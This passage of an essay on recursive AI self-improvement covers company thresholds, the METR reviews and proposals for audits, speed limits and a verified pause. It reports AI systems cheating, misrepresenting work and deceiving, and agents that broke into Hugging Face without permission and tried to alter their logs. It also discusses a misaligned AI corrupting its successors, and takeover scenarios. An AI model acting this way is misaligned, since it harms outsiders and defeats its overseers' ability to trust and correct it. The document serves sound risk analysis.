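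Chan and colleagues expect people to lose expertise as well as time. Researchers who no longer do the work themselves have fewer chances to notice a problem and gradually forget how to recognise one. This handover has already begun. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

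AI systems could supervise other AI systems at the same speed, and to some extent they already do. Anthropic's automated code reviewer is a useful second check, but it would have missed about two-thirds of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website. Chan and colleagues say nobody has yet found a reliable way to use AI for oversight. A reviewer trained much like the system it checks may also share its blind spots.

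### Flaws that pass to successors

AI systems that do research can write training data for the next system and help decide which version of it to keep, so a flaw in one generation can affect the next. Ord warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. This corruption could also happen by accident. Anthropic thinks the rare cases of misalignment in today's models might become more frequent and harder to understand as those models build their successors.

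A small risk can add up over many generations. As a toy example, suppose each generation has a 2% chance of acquiring a serious flaw, independently of the others. The chance that none of 20 generations acquires one is 0.98^20, or about 67%. That leaves about a 33% chance that at least one generation acquires a flaw, which it may then pass on.

| Chance of a flaw in each generation | After 5 generations | After 20 generations | After 50 generations |
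|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

The 2% is made up, and the real chance could change from one generation to the next. It might fall as researchers learn more, or rise as the systems become harder to understand. The risks are also unlikely to be independent, because each generation would probably use many of the same methods as the last, so if one is sound, the next is more likely to be. In the extreme case, where the same weakness decides the outcome for every generation, the total risk stays at 2%.

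The calculation also leaves out repairs. If people have a 25% chance of finding and removing an existing flaw in each generation, the chance that the twentieth system is flawed falls to about 7%. Without repairs, the risk is 33% whether the twenty generations take ten years or one, but the faster pace cuts the time people have to examine each system from six months to 18 days. A misaligned system could make repair harder still if it runs the tests meant to find the flaw.

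### Faults in current systems

Some of these faults already exist in milder form. Chan and colleagues report that today's AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that recent generations are harder to oversee. They also describe a 2026 company evaluation in which AI agents acted outside their authorised scope.

A system may cheat simply because training rewarded high scores, however it got them, so these faults are not evidence that current systems have long-term plans of their own. People also discovered the faults, so human oversight still works at least some of the time. But AI research can go wrong without hostile intent. If an AI doing research reports that a failed experiment worked, the company may build its next model on the mistake. The more research the company hands over to AI, the less likely anyone is to repeat the experiment.

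OpenAI has acknowledged part of the problem. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced it had built an automated research intern, the company also raised serious, unresolved safety questions about AI that helps build more powerful successors.

### Defences that need factories and laws

Ord's more general worry about speed is that a self-improvement loop would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them.

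Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines, both of which AI could help design faster. A virus then copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. The danger could be greater if AI systems became good at biology before developers had adequate safeguards against misuse.

In computer security, defenders have a better chance of keeping up because attack and defence both take place largely on computers, but defence still depends partly on people. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic says the main difficulty is now repairing flaws fast enough rather than finding them. Until an organisation installs a repair, an attacker who finds the same flaw can still exploit it.

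Laws and institutions adapt slowly. If AI progresses ten times as fast as it does now, it will advance by 20 years' worth of today's progress in the two years a government might take to pass a law. Anthropic notes that greater intelligence cannot bring forward an election whose date is set by a constitution, or quickly discover what a drug does over decades of use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers may have to pace AI development so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

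Physical constraints would slow some threats too. A weapon that needs rare materials and a new factory would face many of the same delays as a vaccine. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They add that progress in fields that favour defenders could make the world more stable. The danger from lagging defences is therefore greatest where a threat can spread by itself or over a computer network.

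Regulation may also hold back useful products more than harmful ones. Astral Codex Ten reports Yudkowsky's argument that a self-driving car has to wait for government approval, while an AI could cause a catastrophe without anyone's permission.

### A lead of a few months

Faster progress makes any lead in time more valuable. At today's pace, a company six months ahead of its nearest rival has made six months' more progress. If both companies advance ten times as fast and stay six months apart, the gap grows to what would take five years at today's pace. Ord therefore expects recursive self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

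Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. *The Free World Must Prevail*, in *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence could provide such a lead by compressing decades of military research into a short time. It cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but lost quickly to an American-led coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. However, the coalition had already built its aircraft and missiles. A company with 20 years of new designs would still have to manufacture the weapons, unless the designs were for software.

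The usual objection, which Kokotajlo (2019) describes and disputes, is that large technological jumps are rare and one project is unlikely to invent more than the rest of the world combined. On this view, rivals would buy or steal the technology, and coalitions would form against whoever was in front. Chan and colleagues likewise think that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power, and they cite an estimate that openly available models are four months behind the best closed ones. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. The gap might shrink if rivals could copy the new methods quickly, or grow if the leading company kept its best systems secret.

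In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, Christiano calculates that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times as productive and still account for only a modest fraction of world output. If the team became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. A rich company would also be more likely to have its property seized than to conquer anyone. However, Christiano agrees with Bostrom that a very fast change could produce a decisive lead, especially if it surprised most of the world. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly have 90% of them because its kind of research had become far more valuable than everything else. He considers this unlikely and thinks clear communication could make it less likely.

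Readers in the same discussion argued about Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spanish soldiers. Critics pointed out that both had help from European diseases and many local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have allies too, and that it might advise one side in a human war and end up in control afterward. An AI could win this way without building an army of machines, but it would need many people to cooperate with it.

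Within a country, a leader who wants to seize power needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could gradually remove this protection by doing the work of the state. A group with secret access to the best systems could also use them to influence important decision-makers.

The prospect of a decisive lead could also be dangerous before anyone has one. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Chan and colleagues add that a country might attack a rival's AI programme, or threaten to, before the rival's lead became decisive.

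### Whether safety research would keep pace

AI systems that do capability research could also work on safety. If safety research became ten times as fast, people could have a decade's worth of it within a year. In an Anthropic experiment on supervising stronger models with weaker ones, AI agents outdid two human researchers, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic thinks well-aligned models might find solutions that people have not thought of, or be wise enough to halt development if they find none.

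Safety research would have to speed up as much as capability research, however. Suppose capability research becomes ten times as fast and safety research five times. After a year, capability research would have advanced by ten years' worth of work and safety research by only five.

There is some reason to expect such a gap, because AI learns most easily where a program can check the answer. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* points out that no such check can confirm that a company has found a good way to use very powerful AI. In research, a program can measure how fast a model trains, but it can't directly measure whether the model will stay honest when nobody can stop it. Anthropic's agents had the easier kind of problem, with a ready-made score.

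People would also have to trust the systems doing the safety research. A misaligned system might produce a convincing method that does not work, and an aligned one might do so by accident. Anthropic admits that people might fail to build and check the tools needed to tell whether models were becoming safer or more dangerous. Part of the work is also deciding which risks to accept, and AI can help people with that but cannot do it for them.

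### Uneven abilities and gradual disasters

AI may also become superhuman in one field at a time. Chan and colleagues think it could surpass people in computer security and mathematics long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond. How much this helps depends on which fields come first. They also expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that companies automate, and an AI that became superhuman at it could soon develop the abilities it still lacked. Superhuman skill at hacking would be dangerous even if the system could do little else.

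A gradual rise is not safe either. Astral Codex Ten notes that in a fast takeoff, the first developer to succeed would have complete control, which a careful developer could use well. In a slow takeoff, companies and governments would compete for years, with many opportunities to influence the outcome but nobody in charge. A reader quoted in the essay argues that the gradual world "isn't actually rosier". Plans would go out of date as new systems changed the situation, and fairly simple AI systems might cause a catastrophe before any system learned to improve itself.

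Bostrom's story of the treacherous turn also begins with AI improving gradually. People have years or decades of experience with AI, including fatal accidents and public debate about them. They go ahead anyway, partly because the accidents have become rarer and partly because whole industries and many scientists' careers depend on the technology.

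## What special care has been proposed and what is in place

In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI launched as a non-profit laboratory, its founders discussed whether the prospect of a hard takeoff was a reason not to publish everything. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had written to Elon Musk, an OpenAI founder, that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might make the world more dangerous. He linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces them.

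Ilya Sutskever, another founder, summed up the essay for Musk. He said that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware could easily build the unsafe kind if OpenAI has published all its work. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but for the time being he wanted to share everything because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) later quoted the exchange to show that Musk had never thought the company's mission included giving away its most advanced systems.

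The leading companies now keep their best methods secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how close a company is to a takeoff. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment. Many of the precautions proposed since 2016 therefore concern what companies should measure, whom they should tell, and when they should slow down.

### Company thresholds for automated research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each named levels of AI research automation at which they intend to take extra precautions. They wrote these rules themselves and can change them. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework and has revised it repeatedly since September 2023. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

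Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways for Anthropic to reach its threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to make as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the baseline pace. For the second test, Anthropic compares its progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so hiring more staff or buying more chips would not be enough. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

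The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each set two levels.

| Company | What it measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace the whole research staff, or helps to double the pace of progress | Closer monitoring of AI development, more security research, systematic checks for misalignment |
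| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security and a safety review |
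| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Still stronger security and a safety review |

OpenAI's "Critical" level requires a much larger speedup than Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI gave the example of a generation of models that takes four weeks, a fifth of the 2024 time, which implies that a generation used to take twenty weeks. If it took ten weeks, the pace would have doubled, which could be enough to meet Anthropic's threshold but would be well short of OpenAI's. For OpenAI, the faster pace would also have to last for several months. At five times the old speed, three months of waiting for confirmation would bring fifteen months' worth of progress. The other half of OpenAI's test, a superhuman research scientist, might give an earlier warning.

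Anthropic's threshold is lower, but crossing it has milder consequences. The company plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would record critical development activity and use AI to look for concerning behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also wants its own testers to find more ways round its safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. Anthropic lists more demanding measures for the whole industry but, Zinner reports, says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

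### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. The company argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, and that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. The model had already reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

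METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why the survey could not support that conclusion. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

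Employees also learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. Five people first gave an answer above the lowest one. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that none of the participants thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but it had only summaries of them.

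METR also objected to the argument itself, because AI that did all the programming, experiments and analysis could make progress enormously faster even if people still chose the direction of research. A company can therefore face a dangerous acceleration while its AI still cannot replace a single researcher. Anthropic's test of the overall pace is better suited to this danger, because the pace can double while people are still in charge of the research.

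METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It also relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

The review also took a long time. METR began on 6 March and delivered its final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that the review did not cover.

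### The dispute over a factor of two

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* in August 2026, after an update to the threshold for research automation. The company said that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research, and rated the overall risk low. According to Webull, it also said that it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered improvements in its models.

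METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, and precautions should begin before the danger is high. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

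Much of the argument was about whether 1.97 counts as two. METR's later estimates of Anthropic's pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so the uncertainty is many times larger than that difference. No measurement available in August could have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A policy with a numerical threshold also needs a rule for doubtful cases, and the cautious rule would be to act once it is plausible that the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic had written in the private version of its report that this was plausible, so under that rule it would have begun the extra precautions in August.

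The company changed its position in November, in documents it filed to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress.

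A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the policy also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. It is sensible to base the decision on expectations, because benchmark scores show faster progress only months after the research that caused it.

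They are also harder for anyone else to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, or state how much acceleration it expected and when. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for future models, among other things, but could not publish them. In the same filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to treat such thresholds loosely. He thinks a company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and will treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed even if it technically falls short. He would still prefer companies to keep to their thresholds in cases that seem not to matter, because outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that companies drop whenever it is inconvenient.

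### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, according to a Reuters report on the 28th. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

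The decision is good evidence that a leading company will delay a product for safety reasons, even with rivals close behind. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself. Shelving a release also does not prevent a company from using the model in its own research, which is the use that matters most in an improvement loop.

### Internal use and the law

Companies use research systems internally before releasing them, so a rule that applies only at public release could take effect one or more model generations too late. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing.

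Internal use can also directly harm people outside the company. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents computer-security tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done.

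Several laws and codes now reach some internal use:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework has to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.
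- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.
- Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.
- The European Union's code of practice (2025) gives companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Act's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the European market, and its preamble makes an exception for some models used only for internal processes.

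California's law comes closest to dealing with an improvement loop, because the state receives information about developers' internal use of AI without waiting for a release. The usual reporting interval of three months roughly suits today's pace of AI development. The state receives summaries of each developer's own assessment, so if a company underestimates an acceleration, the summary it sends will probably contain the same error.

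Chan and colleagues, citing Kwon and Casper's *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation* (2026) among other work, conclude that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI for AI research or do not specify which figures companies have to report. A company could therefore publish a framework, follow it and never tell a government how much faster its research had become.

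### What companies could report

Chan and his co-authors want governments to consider requiring every leading developer to report standard figures. To judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely, a government would need to know how a company divides its research budget between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Economists lacked this information when they tried to estimate the returns to research effort. To notice an explosion starting, a government would need to know what share of research contributions comes from AI and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. Companies would also report how they decide to use a system more widely internally, how they oversee it and what has gone wrong.

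Ord's mathematics gives a reason to add generation times to this list, since growth depends heavily on whether the rounds of improvement are getting shorter. A company could report when each new model became available to most of its staff, as Anthropic did for METR. These dates would reveal little about how the models work, so a company would have less reason to keep them secret.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee and stop its agents, and how it divides its compute. The company proposes that the public follow the same figures at other leading companies. Each company currently chooses what to publish, and Chan and colleagues find the resulting disclosures incomplete and uneven.

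### Outside auditors

Figures that a company reports about itself need checking. Chan and his co-authors suggest that accredited private auditors or government bodies could evaluate a system before the company uses it internally. Auditors could also work inside the company permanently, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at American nuclear power plants.

Outside reviewers' access has so far depended on what the company was willing to grant. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced a plan for embedded evaluators with much wider access.

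In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes that access as similar to an employee's and says the company has begun working with such evaluators. He adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. Wider access would have helped with the February survey, where METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Readers of METR's later assessment would still have had to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic redacted parts of it. One solution would be to give a government body the unredacted version, so that a company could protect its methods from rivals without being the only judge of what the evidence means.

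### Limits on the pace of progress

Reports and audits provide information but do not slow AI development. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory government testing for several dangers, including automated AI research. His November essay goes further and outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier of AI. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

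Chan and colleagues similarly suggest limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Suppose a law allowed no more progress in any three months than used to take six. A company working at twice the old pace would just meet the limit. One working at ten times the old pace would reach it after about 18 days and would have to hold its models at that level for the remaining ten weeks, which it could spend testing them.

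The difficulty is measuring progress. Under METR's range of estimates, Anthropic could be well within a limit of twice the old pace by one method and 45% over it by another. A company could also choose the benchmarks on which it appeared to improve most slowly. A limit that covered only released models would not restrict the improvement loop. A workable law would need an agreed measure and evaluators who could apply it to unreleased models.

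Another option is to act on the hardware. Chan and his co-authors propose that governments work with data-centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads. That could stop a runaway research programme while customers kept using existing systems. The operator would have to tell the two kinds of work apart quickly.

### A verified joint pause

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow work on the most advanced AI, or halt it for a time. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. One company could pause at once, but Anthropic thought this would mostly change who was in the lead.

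A joint pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. They would have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic compares this with the treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that such arrangements took decades to build.

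Amodei's November essay is less favourable to a pause. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wants to slow development instead, and would stop if he no longer believed it could be done safely. The two positions overlap, since Anthropic's offer always depended on verification that does not yet exist. But a government that followed Amodei would begin by limiting the pace of domestic development, while one that wanted the option of a pause would have to invest in verification now.

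Countries can make some preparations without a treaty. Chan and colleagues recommend that they share incident reports, agree on norms for reporting early-warning signs, fund research on verification and run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. Amodei mentions that the White House is already working to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Rivals, competition law and state power

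The usual objection to slowing down is that rivals would not slow down too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls Anthropic's proposal an extremely complex form of arms control and states in a heading that the AI race cannot slow down. Anthropic accepts much of this, and warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. If openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones, as one estimate suggests, a company that paused alone would lose its lead over them in about that time.

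The objection is strong against a pause by one company, but much weaker against reporting and audits, which take little of a company's time. It also depends on a rival being able to continue independently. A rival that relies on copying the leader's methods would slow down too, if the leader could protect those methods from theft.

Companies that agree to slow down risk breaking competition law, which forbids many agreements between rivals to hold back their products. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts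 consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that imposed the same speed limit on every developer would largely avoid the problem, because companies would not need to make agreements with competitors.

The state could abuse such a law. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule might let a government slow down every company except one it favoured. In an intelligence explosion, even a short exemption could give that company a decisive lead. Published criteria and auditors independent of the officials enforcing the limit would reduce this danger, but neither would protect much against a government determined to ignore its own rules.

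### Delayed benefits and wide access

Slower progress would also delay benefits such as medical cures, and people those cures could have saved would die in the meantime. Amodei gives these benefits as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause. The harm from a pause depends on what it covers. If it covered only building stronger systems, researchers could still use existing ones to look for treatments, and testing a drug in patients takes years in any case. Anyone deciding on a pause would have to weigh a delay of several months against a loss of control that people might never be able to reverse.

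Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching organisation fast.ai, objects to restricting who may build AI. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that strict licensing and surveillance of AI development would concentrate power in governments and a few large companies, which would be a grave danger if AI becomes as powerful as supporters of such rules expect. He would rather regulate harmful uses and give many people access to the technology so that they can study it, find its faults and build defences.

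His argument is strongest for a soft takeoff, in which people have time to build those defences and no developer is far ahead. In a hard takeoff, a company that published a model would be giving the public an old system while working with a much better one itself. Publishing the training methods as well would narrow the gap, but mainly for people with enough hardware to use them. Sutskever described this danger in 2016.

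Chan and colleagues propose giving citizens and civil-society groups timely access to AI systems that can help them detect and contest unlawful uses of AI, which would address part of Howard's concern. A company could provide this access without publishing the model or its training methods. But the public would then depend on the company, or on a government, to keep the access open, and Howard's argument is largely a warning against that kind of dependence.
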